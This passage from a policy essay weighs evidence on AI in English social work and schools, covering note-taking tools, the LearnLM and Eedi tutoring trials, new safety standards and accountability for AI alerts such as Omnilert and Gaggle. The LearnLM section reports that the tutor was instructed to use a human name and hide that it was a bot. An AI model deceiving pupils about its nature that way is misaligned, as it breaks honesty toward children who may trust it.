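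Practitioners reply that much of a social worker's writing involves little thought and leaves less time for it. The National Workload Action Group, which England's Department for Education set up to reduce unnecessary work, considered AI as part of its review. Research in Practice's report on the subject cites a survey of 350 social workers, who worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. About a third spent no time on reflective practice, meaning deliberate thought about their own work, which suggests that writing doesn't reliably produce reflection.

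Taking notes also interrupts people's thinking during a conversation. Some of Morgan's staff said manual recording used to take up 30% to 40% of the time in some complex meetings, because everyone had to stop while somebody wrote notes. On a home visit, a social worker who is typing may miss the boy's glance at his uncle.

Research in Practice's review was broadly favourable to AI but sceptical about the savings. It drew on 18 interviews, two focus groups and discussions with councils. Some users said that their work had shifted from writing records to checking them, which can be slow when a draft is inaccurate or lacks nuance. People also worried that staff, particularly those who were newly qualified, would rely too much on AI and think less critically. The review did not assume that any time saved would go to children. It also acknowledged that its consultation had not included children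 and families.

The two sides are largely talking about different kinds of writing. Copying a date of birth into a fourth form teaches a social worker nothing about the child, and a transcript can record a conversation better than she can. Writing and judging are hardest to separate when she explains what the facts mean. A council could let software produce the transcript and fill in the forms, but have her write that explanation before she sees any software draft of it, although this would save her less time.

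This division of labour is harder to apply when the wording is itself the decision. In England, an education, health and care plan sets out the support that a council must provide for a child with special educational needs. Research in Practice includes these plans among the documents that AI might draft. Suppose a therapist recommends 30 minutes of individual speech therapy a week for a girl, and the draft plan promises "regular access to speech and language therapy". The phrase is a reasonable summary, but if it stays in the plan, the girl could lose her weekly therapy, because her parents would struggle to prove that one session a term was not regular.

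To catch this, a caseworker has to compare the draft with every professional's report, line by line. Software might also help, for instance by flagging each promise of support that doesn't specify a number of hours. But a caseworker who reads only the draft will probably find it clear and well organised, and the parents may not discover the problem until the therapist doesn't arrive.

### What carers think of AI notes

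Most evaluations of note-taking tools ask staff for their views. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed carers, whose conversations with staff these tools may record. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed answers from 1,102. About half looked after someone who had had a social care needs assessment.

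Each participant read about a social worker assessing what help Alex needs. Alex has mobility problems and becomes tearful during the assessment. In one version, the social worker typed notes throughout. In another, AI summarised a recording, and the social worker checked the summary and corrected it where necessary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording. Participants then rated the process on nine aspects of fairness. The table gives five of the average ratings, where 5 is the most favourable.

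| Aspect of the process | Social worker's notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

Carers rated checked AI notes about the same as the social worker's own on six of the nine aspects, including the first three in the table. They rated the checked notes lower for privacy, for treating Alex as a person and for collecting only the information needed. They rated unchecked notes lower than checked ones on everything except the amount of information collected.

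The sample was not representative of the public, and the scenario involved an adult who needed practical help. A parent who feared losing a child might react quite differently to a recording. The experiment also told participants that the social worker had corrected the summary where necessary. Carers were therefore approving of a process in which errors had been corrected, and a council whose staff skim the notes for a few minutes could not honestly claim the same approval.

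In their written comments, many carers wanted the social worker to ask for consent first. Some wanted the person being assessed to receive a copy of the summary and be able to correct it. The summary would then be read by someone who was at the visit and has good reason to care about the result. North Tyneside and Northumberland have tried something similar in children's services, where families and social workers wrote records together on tablets. Research in Practice reports that families could see what went into the file and that the process felt inclusive.

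Social workers need to handle a family's corrections carefully, because a parent who has harmed a child may want to remove accurate statements as well as false ones. They can record the disagreement and leave the original sentence in place. Posting a copy would not help a mother who cannot read the letters about her benefits. Someone would have to go through the record with her at the next visit and ask what was missing, and she could then mention her sister.

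## What happens to human relationships

The mother will mention her sister only if she is willing to talk. She may have learned to tell officials as little as possible, or she may fear that the council will start asking questions about her sister too. Teaching and social work are relationship-based, meaning that they work partly through the relationship with the child or family.

This gives defenders of the rule an argument that doesn't depend on who makes better decisions, because even a correct decision can fail a child if it is reached without the relationship. Suppose software correctly works out that the boy needs breakfast at school and that his mother needs to see a doctor. She may throw away a letter about this but see a doctor if someone she trusts tells her she should.

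Many people would also want a child to have adults who know and like him even if it made no difference to his health or his marks. Research can't settle that, but it can test the practical claim. That claim holds only if relationships cause better outcomes, rather than just being correlated with them, and if software either can't do the same job or its use weakens relationships between adults and children.

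### Teachers and attainment

Pupils who get on well with their teachers tend to do better at school. In 2011, Debora Roorda and colleagues combined 99 studies covering preschool to secondary school. They found fairly strong links between good relationships and pupils' engagement, and weaker links with achievement. But teachers may find it easier to like pupils who work hard, and a supportive home could produce both the good relationship and the good marks.

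Changes in how long teachers and pupils spend together provide better evidence of cause. In 2022, Leigh Wedenoja, John Papay and Matthew Kraft studied pupils in Tennessee who happened to have the same teacher for a second year. These pupils scored slightly higher on tests than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and had fewer absences and suspensions.

The economist Roland Fryer ran an experiment in 50 primary schools in Houston. In randomly chosen schools, teachers specialised in the subjects they taught best, so each teacher saw more pupils for less time. Scores on a combined index of reading and mathematics fell by about 0.11 standard deviations a year, although specialisation should have raised them by improving lessons. Fryer attributes the fall to teachers having fewer interactions with each pupil and therefore teaching them less effectively, although the disruption of a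 new timetable may also have contributed. The experiment did not involve AI, but AI tutors offer schools a similar trade-off, in which pupils get more expert instruction from a source with less knowledge of each pupil.

### Live people and screens

Very young children can learn much more from a live person than from a recording. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, Mandarin speakers read to and played with nine-month-old American babies over 12 sessions. The babies kept an ability to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart, which babies who hear only English normally lose. Babies who watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers showed no such benefit. Gabrielle Strouse and Jennifer Samson's 2021 meta-analysis found that children up to the age of six learned about half a standard deviation less from video than from a person, and that the gap was smaller for older children.

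Young children may learn less from a recording than from a person because a recording can't respond to them. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. Children learned the verbs from an adult in the room or on a live video call, but not from a recording of an adult talking to another child.

Software can also respond to what a child says. In a 2022 experiment by Ying Xu and colleagues, 117 children aged three to six listened to a story from either an adult or a conversational program. Some of the adults and programs stopped to ask questions and react to the answers. The questions helped children understand the story, and the program's questions helped about as much as an adult's.

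These findings give schools a good reason to keep small children away from recorded lessons. They offer much less support for the view that only a human can teach. However, a single story can't show whether a child would still want to answer a program's questions after a term.

### Social workers and families

Social workers often describe the relationship as the foundation of their work, but there is less causal evidence for its effects than in teaching. A 2005 review in Milwaukee reported that 74.5% of children with only one caseworker had reached a permanent home, compared with 17.5% of those with two. Changing workers may well delay a child's case, but a longer case also gives its worker more time to leave, so slow cases would have more workers even if the changes did no harm.

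Experiments have been less encouraging. Donald Forrester and colleagues trained child protection workers in one English authority in motivational interviewing, a way of talking that aims to win people's cooperation. They reported in 2018 that the training made workers slightly more skilled but did not make parents more engaged. The improvement in skill may have been too small to affect parents' engagement.

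In the Family Nurse Partnership, the same nurse visits a young first-time mother from pregnancy until her child turns two. A trial with about 1,600 mothers in England, published in 2016, found no improvement in any of its four main outcomes, which included children's emergency hospital visits. A later follow-up found that children whose mothers had been in the programme were somewhat more likely to have reached a good level of development by the end of their first school year.

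Parents may still need a relationship with a social worker before they will tell them anything, though these studies did not directly measure this. A council could reasonably protect the relationship for that reason. Protecting it for its proven benefits would be harder to justify, since several years of regular visits from a trusted nurse produced only modest benefits.

### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

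Most tests of AI tutors measure only how much pupils learn, but a trial in England also recorded what experienced teachers changed when an AI talked to pupils. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), researchers added LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, to the maths platform of Eedi, a London company. Google and Eedi both had an interest in a good result.

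The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 pupils a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 had a text conversation, and for each conversation the platform chose at random between a human tutor alone and LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When supervising, they approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

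The table gives the share of pupils' answers that were correct after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

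On the first two measures, supervised LearnLM and the human tutors did about equally well. The 5.5-point difference on new topics was the result that attracted attention. Its 95% interval, −1.4 to +12.4 points, includes zero. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM really did better, which leaves about a 1 in 16 chance that it didn't. Eedi announced that the combination "outperforms" human support, but later described the findings as "signposts, not conclusions" in *Launched*, its post about the next trial.

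LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors approved 76.4% of them with no change or a change of one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. A later check of the edits found five factual errors and nothing harmful, so the mathematics needed very little correction. The tutors' edits mostly changed how the AI treated the pupil.

Of the 926 drafts that tutors altered, 44.3% needed a change of pace. LearnLM had instructions to guide pupils with questions, and it kept asking them after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described a pupil who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the AI was still asking why the answer was right. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or personality of a message. Tutors added personal touches and removed emojis that pupils might find fake. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record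 of earlier conversations.

Some of this kindness may have limited what pupils learned. An episode of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast with Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, suggests that LearnLM did better on new topics because it kept asking questions where hurried human tutors cut pupils' thinking short. If so, a tutor who let a frustrated pupil move on may have kept the pupil's goodwill but taught them less. Deciding when to push a pupil and when to stop takes professional judgement, and the trial can't show how often the tutors got it right.

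### Why the trial says little about AI alone

Stanford University's SCALE initiative, in its *Research Notes*, took the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The trial did not test that, because no pupil received an unsupervised message. The 76.4% approval rate can also understate how much the tutors did. If their changes had fallen at random, a conversation with eight drafts would have had about a 91% chance of containing at least one changed draft (1 − 0.744⁸).

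Nobody knows what would have happened without those changes. Some pupils might have become annoyed and closed the chat, and a few would have received a wrong explanation. Others might have answered two more questions and learned more. A reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* objected that pupils in the supervised conversations effectively had two tutors. That description is fair, so the trial in effect compared two tutors with one.

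The pupils also didn't know when they were talking to an AI. They had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of conversation. LearnLM's instructions gave it a human tutor's name and told it not to let pupils know it was a bot. One suggested reply to a rude pupil asked him to remember that he was speaking to a real person. This was partly true, because a teacher approved every message. The pupils' cooperation may have depended on believing they were talking to a person, so pupils might respond differently to a tutor identified as software.

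### Larger trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a second trial from April to July 2026. Under the registered plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil received one of four kinds of help throughout the trial: standard materials, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, or a supervised AI tutor with information about the pupil's history.

The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils in ten schools. After any kind of tutoring, pupils answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after the standard materials. The AI no longer led the human tutors. Neither kind of tutoring raised scores on Star Maths, a broad standardised test, which 916 pupils took both before and after the trial. Girls seemed to benefit from tutoring while boys may have done worse, but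 subgroup results are often due to chance.

The flat Star Maths scores may partly reflect how little tutoring there was. Pupils used the platform for about half an hour a week over ten weeks, and got help only when they made a mistake. The trial could also have missed a small benefit, because its planned sample gave it only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI versions. NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, a much larger trial of an older kind of tutoring software, covered 10,369 primary pupils in 63 schools. It found that pupils with access to the adaptive maths program made one month's extra progress on Star Maths.

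Giving the AI a summary of each pupil's past mistakes and work habits made little difference. The summary didn't include whether the pupil was tired, proud or worried about his mother, so this result doesn't show that knowing a pupil is unhelpful. The trial also didn't compare AI with the pupils' own teachers. The human tutors were strangers on a text chat, and a teacher was in the room whichever kind of help a pupil received.

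In September 2026, Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI writes to pupils directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong. Groot told The 74 that having expert tutors monitor every conversation was "not a scalable solution". The trial should provide the missing evidence on AI tutors that work without a person checking each message. Other products may do worse. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published in December 2026, found AI maths teaching fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that the tool studied struggled to give pupils good feedback.

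AI has also raised test scores in lessons that a teacher led. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with the AI, and then led a discussion. Scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classes (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), and pupils who were already strong gained most.

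The researchers give the teachers much of the credit, including for the relationships that learning depends on. They may be right, but their trial can't confirm it. Both groups had teachers and only one had Gemini, so the trial measured the effect of adding Gemini. To measure what the teachers added, the trial would have needed some classes that used Gemini without a teacher.

### Pupils who feel less connected

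*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Half of the American pupils surveyed agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, a loss that test scores would not show. Education Week (2025) reports that 47% of teachers also worried that AI was weakening pupils' connections with each other.

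The surveys covered about 1,000 pupils aged roughly 14 to 18, 1,000 parents and 800 teachers, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. NPR's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) reports that pupils were more likely to have concerns of this kind in schools where AI was common. AI could be weakening relationships in these schools, but they may also have larger classes or higher staff turnover. The surveys did not follow the same pupils before and after their schools adopted AI. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

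Even so, pupils know best whether they feel connected to their teachers. A school could learn more by asking them the same neutral question each term, such as how well their teacher knows them, and by introducing its AI tools in some classes before others.

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reports in *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026) that on the current path, generative AI's potential risks to students "overshadow the benefits". According to Fortune (2026), the underlying study drew on hundreds of interviews, focus groups and consultations, and on more than 400 studies. The risks it identified include "artificial intimacy" and a loss of trust between people.

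Brookings called its study a "premortem", an exercise in which people think about how a project might fail before it does. This is a good way to find risks, but it can't show how common they are. In *NEPC Review*, Penuel (2026) criticised the report for not weighing its evidence systematically. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers, and reported that this research had largely not examined pupils' social and emotional development. Brookings may be right about relationships, but nobody has yet done the experiments that would show it.

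### Schools that run lessons by software

A few schools use software instead of subject teachers. At Alpha School, a private chain that began in Austin, Texas, pupils learn academic subjects from adaptive software for about two hours a day and spend the afternoons on workshops and projects. Adults called guides motivate them but do not teach the subjects. In London, David Game College began a similar course in 2024, staffed by learning coaches, for about 20 pupils preparing for GCSEs.

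Alpha's supporters would say that the school strengthens relationships, because the guides have no lessons to prepare and can concentrate on the children. If software can explain fractions well, an adult may do more good by finding out why a girl has stopped trying. But a teacher also gets to know the girl by explaining fractions to her, because the teacher sees which mistakes embarrass her and whether she asks for help. A guide with a dashboard may see only that she has stopped trying.

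Alpha says, based on its own comparisons, that its pupils learn twice as fast as others. Its families in Austin can afford fees of around $40,000 a year. Their children might do well in many schools, particularly with so much adult attention, so it is hard to tell from the results how much the software contributes.

Online charter schools, which are publicly funded American schools that pupils attend from home, offer a larger comparison, with worse results. In 2015, researchers at Stanford's CREDO centre matched their pupils with similar pupils in ordinary schools. The online pupils made much less progress, by about 0.25 standard deviations a year in maths and 0.10 in reading. The matching may not fully account for the problems elsewhere that often lead families to choose these schools, and the software was far less capable than today's. But better explanations might not have solved the problem.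 No More Marking, an assessment company, argues that an AI tutor has to replace the structure and discipline of a classroom. Alpha employs adults to supply some of that structure, whereas a pupil at home may have nobody to do so.

### Whether saved time reaches children

Supporters of AI promise that it will help children by freeing staff to spend time with them. For this to happen, the software has to save time, staff have to spend some of that time with children, and the children have to benefit from it.

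The evidence that AI saves time is fairly good. In a 2024 trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, 259 science teachers in England planned lessons either using ChatGPT with a guide or without AI. Those using ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week on planning, compared with 81 for the others. Independent reviewers saw no difference in lesson quality. Fesler and colleagues likewise conclude that AI can cut planning time without making lessons worse. For social work, the evidence is mostly workers' own reports of the time they save.

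Far less is known about how staff use the time they save. Some of the teachers in the YouGov poll worked fewer hours, presumably keeping the saved time for themselves. Pupils may still benefit, because a less exhausted teacher may be more patient or stay in the job longer. One social worker interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute used some of the saved time to message children. But a council could respond to the savings by giving each worker more cases, and every child might then get less attention than before.

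A simple calculation shows how much depends on this:

minutes for pupils = minutes saved × share of them spent with pupils.

If a teacher saves 25 minutes a week and spends a third of that time with pupils, she has about 8 more minutes for them. That is roughly 3 seconds for each of the 150 pupils she teaches, or enough time for a proper conversation every week with one pupil who is struggling. The time is more likely to help if the school decides in advance who should get it.

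Whether extra time with an adult helps children depends on how that time is used. In Chicago, Jonathan Guryan and colleagues reported in 2023 that a daily maths lesson with one tutor for every two pupils raised teenagers' maths scores by 0.18 to 0.40 standard deviations. In England, 21 authorities placed social workers in randomly chosen secondary schools, aiming to reduce child protection enquiries, but a 2023 evaluation found no reduction. School staff and pupils often valued having the social workers there, and some benefits may not show up in official enquiries.

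No study appears to have followed every step from an AI tool saving an adult time, to the adult spending that time with a child, to the child being better off as a result. The time saved in the Swindon pilot doesn't show whether social workers spent more time with families. A council could start to find out by recording how many hours its social workers spend with families before and after they get a transcription tool.

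### England's standards on emotional development

In January 2026, without waiting for this evidence, England's Department for Education added sections on emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation to *Generative AI*, its product safety standards. In her *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson said AI that mimics human social cues can lead children to trust it and confide in it too much. She also cited a consultation with more than a thousand young people, who wanted AI to support, not replace, their relationships with teachers and friends.

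The standards expect suppliers not to make a product seem like a person. An AI tutor should avoid starting sentences with "I think", and should not have a name or avatar that suggests an identity, except in short, clearly marked role play such as practising French in a pretend café. It should not invite pupils to talk about their feelings, try to build a personal relationship, or tell them things like "You can trust me". It should remind them that AI cannot replace real relationships, for instance by suggesting they ask a classmate or teacher.

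LearnLM's instructions in the 2025 trial, which were to use a tutor's name and hide that it was a bot, would conflict with several of these expectations. The trial took place before the new sections existed, and a teacher supervised each message. In an unsupervised product, following the same instructions would deceive the pupil. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies suspects that many tools schools already use or are considering would not meet the new standards.

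Products should also have time limits that pupils can't bypass. Teachers can override a limit if they record why. The software should detect repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session and disclosures about feelings or family, and notify the safeguarding lead of worrying patterns. Teachers should receive reports on how much each pupil uses the product and how personal the conversations are, without seeing exactly what the pupil wrote.

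These rules are sensibly cautious, but they conflict with each other. A pupil who learns that personal remarks can trigger a report may stop making them, even to the one listener he was willing to tell. A pupil who is reluctant to end a session may be lonely, or may just want to finish the exercise. The safeguarding lead would have to find out which, on top of dealing with the false alarms she already receives.

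The evidence behind the time limits also comes mostly from adults. In a 2025 experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. This may be because lonely people used it more. For children, the department is acting on a plausible risk before anyone has measured it. That is easier to defend for a rule against AI posing as a friend than for a specific time limit.

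The standards also cover only products for use in education. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 42% of pupils said they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship. When the school's AI tutor prompts a girl to stop for the evening, she can open another chatbot on her own phone, which may have a name and store what she said yesterday. Her school's safeguarding lead will not hear about those conversations.

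## Who answers for the decision

If the girl comes to serious harm after one of those conversations, her parents will ask why nobody at school noticed. The safeguarding lead may have to tell them what the school knew, although she could not have seen what the girl typed on her own phone. Whether anyone owes the family compensation is a separate question.

### Accountable, liable and in control

The word "responsible" has several meanings. A person is accountable for a decision if she has to explain and justify it. She is liable if she faces legal consequences for it, such as paying damages or losing her professional registration. She is in control if she could have changed the result. A social worker who records a home visit that never happened is accountable, liable and in control.

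Accountability and legal liability often fall on someone other than the person who made the decision. A director of children's services is accountable for decisions she did not make, and an employer can owe damages for an employee's negligence even if no manager did anything wrong. A council can also be accountable without being liable. In *HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a council does not take on a duty of care to a child just by investigating and monitoring her family. A council that wrongly closes a referral may therefore face a public inquiry but owe the child no damages for negligence.

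A software supplier decides how its product works, but its contract is usually with the school or council, and it seldom has to explain anything to a family.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She called this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

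One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the aircraft to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Public accounts concentrated on the serious mistakes the pilots then made. She drew attention to the years of automation that had left them badly prepared to take over.

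Social workers who feel fully responsible for AI-written notes but have little time to check them are in a similar position. So is a teacher whose school holds her responsible for marks given by software she did not choose.

The person nearest to a failure may still deserve some of the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted both the driver and Uber, which had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road, and Uber could have kept a second person in the car. To tell whether someone is in a moral crumple zone, we have to compare the blame they receive with what they could have changed.

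### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County's public schools, in Maryland, began using Omnilert's gun detection system in 2023. The software searches security camera images for anything that looks like a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained staff in the district's safety office review each alert. They either validate it and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. Principals also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes".

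At 7.04 that evening, the system flagged a 16-year-old boy outside Kenwood High School. He was waiting for a lift home after football practice and holding a bag of crisps. By 7.06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and an officer from the county police had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. The system sent the cancellation by text message.

The principal did not see that message. At 7.17 she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, the officer rang the local police station. The first police car arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers found no gun. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the boy said they had pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

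The human reviewers had reached the right answer within two minutes. Their review determined whether the safety office called the police, but the principal could bypass it by phone.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of the findings. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened a link to the video and enlarged the image, and investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation text. She told them she had tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove this.

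The alert itself may have misled her. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), it put the probability of a gun at 90%. Yet the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. The two figures measure different things, since an alert about a police officer's holstered gun would be correct but need no call. Even so, a principal who knew how few alerts had required a call would have had good reason to doubt the 90% figure.

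The inspector general found no sign of racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position of the boy's hand. The boy's grandfather was not persuaded. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys, who are Black, had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, so examining the software can't settle it.

Several people and organisations could have prevented the armed response.

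| Who | Part in the incident | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | Its software raised the alert | How sensitive the software is, and how clearly it shows a cancellation |
| District managers | Set up the alert system | Who receives alerts, and how staff learn to use them |
| Safety staff | Cancelled the alert | They could have rung the principal |
| Principal | Reported the alert to the school's officer | She could have waited until she reached the safety staff |
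| Police | Sent armed officers | They could have asked the colleague who had helped cancel the alert |

School officials said at the time that the system had worked as intended, and the district's main remedy was to retrain staff. This response treats the incident as a failure by the people nearest to it. The Baltimore Banner also quotes Julian Jones, a county councillor and former fire chief, who said that very bad outcomes involve "multiple failure points".

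The principal was partly in a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. She could have waited, but anyone who believes that a pupil has a gun has a strong reason not to. Managers had sent her an alarming picture although she had no role in reviewing it. The inspector general recommended retraining and also asked the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts.

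Four current and former pupils sued on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The pupils allege that Omnilert's own human reviewers saw the image first and passed it on. If so, people reviewed the alert twice before the police arrived, wrongly the first time and correctly the second. The pupils want damages and an order barring such systems until the county has adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. No court has tested these allegations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry for the fear" the pupils and their families had experienced.

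The constitutional claims show how liability can reach managers. Under Section 1983, the federal law involved, a county is liable for an employee's violation of someone's rights only if the violation resulted from the county's own policy or custom, which can include a serious failure to train staff. Missing attendance records could therefore matter as much as the principal's phone call.

### Software that reads pupils' messages

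Many more pupils encounter software that scans what they write for signs of violence or self-harm. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it to American schools. Ten companies said they used AI to flag activity, but only six said they had a team of people to review what it flagged. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. Two offered to respond to crises with their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

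Where the company has no reviewers, the first person to assess an alert is normally someone at the school, who may be asleep when it arrives. Some districts have used police to cover for school staff. WHYY reports that police in Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, answered alerts from GoGuardian Beacon when staff were unavailable.

Companies seldom publish their rates of false alarms. The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle, one of the largest products, flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 alerts about homework. By the officials' standard, Gaggle was right about a third of the time, slightly better than the imaginary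 alert software described earlier. We can't tell from these records how many pupils in danger it missed.

Some false alarms take up only a little staff time, but others have led to arrest. In 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. She answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, in a chat linked to her school account. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents say they couldn't speak to her until the next day, and that officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

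Each party could blame someone or something else. The girl's mother blamed technology that ignores context. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The school could cite a new state law requiring it to report any threat of mass violence to the police. If staff believed they had no choice under that law, the person who reviewed the alert had little control over what happened next.

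We don't know how often this happens. WHYY cites a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which 44% of teachers knew of at least one pupil at their school whom police had contacted because of monitoring software. Those pupils include some who needed help, and the survey doesn't show what share of alerts lead to police contact.

The software has also brought help in some cases. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*, a critical summary of a New York Times report, cites a police visit to a family in Neosho, Missouri, in the middle of the night. According to the Times report, the officer came because the family's daughter had told a friend that she planned to kill herself, and the software had alerted a school counsellor. By the time her mother and the officer reached her, she had already harmed herself, and they rushed her to hospital.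 Officials in Lawrence also say that monitoring has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Suppliers' totals of lives saved are less convincing. Education Week (2021) reports that Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in a year. Gaggle counted reports from school districts and messages that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Many people who make such a plan do not die, so a count of plans must exceed the number of deaths prevented.

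*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* offers better evidence of benefit. It compared 65 American counties that had sustained use of Beacon with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties that used the software. The researchers caution that this does not prove Beacon caused the difference. Counties that bought Beacon may also have hired more counsellors, and suicide is so rare that a small county's rate can swing widely from year to year.

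It can also be hard to tell whether an alert helped or harmed a child. In Polk County, Florida, officers said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation, or about one alert in seven. Nobody appears to have tracked how the 72 children fared afterwards. Some of the hospitalisations may have saved a life, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye says that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

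### Whether responsibility should follow control

One view is that final responsibility must rest with the professional who acts on the output. This is broadly the Department for Education's position on marking. The main argument for it rests on what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it, and nobody has to answer for it. The Tennessee case shows how easily this happens.

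Making a person answerable can also improve her work. In a later flight simulation, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. But those students had accurate gauges to check, and a social worker with no access to a recording can't check an AI summary more thoroughly just because she will have to answer for it.

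The opposing view is that responsibility should lie with those who control the system, including the supplier that designed it and the managers who bought it. It is unfair to blame people for things they could not have changed, and blame is unlikely to prevent the next failure if it falls on someone who can't fix the cause. Samira Sadeghi of the Confederation of School Trusts argues in *AI is not primarily a technology issue. It's a governance issue* (2026) that a school's board is responsible for making sure AI is safe and accountable. She adds that suppliers increasingly build AI into products schools already use, often without the schools seeking it out. It is hard to justify holding a teacher solely responsible for a feature that a supplier added in an update.

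Liability also affects how a supplier designs its product. Omnilert has faced lawsuits over both kinds of error. Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that, because of where the cameras were, the company's system missed the gun a 17-year-old used to kill another pupil and himself. Landes reports in *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student* that a pupil sued Omnilert over that failure.

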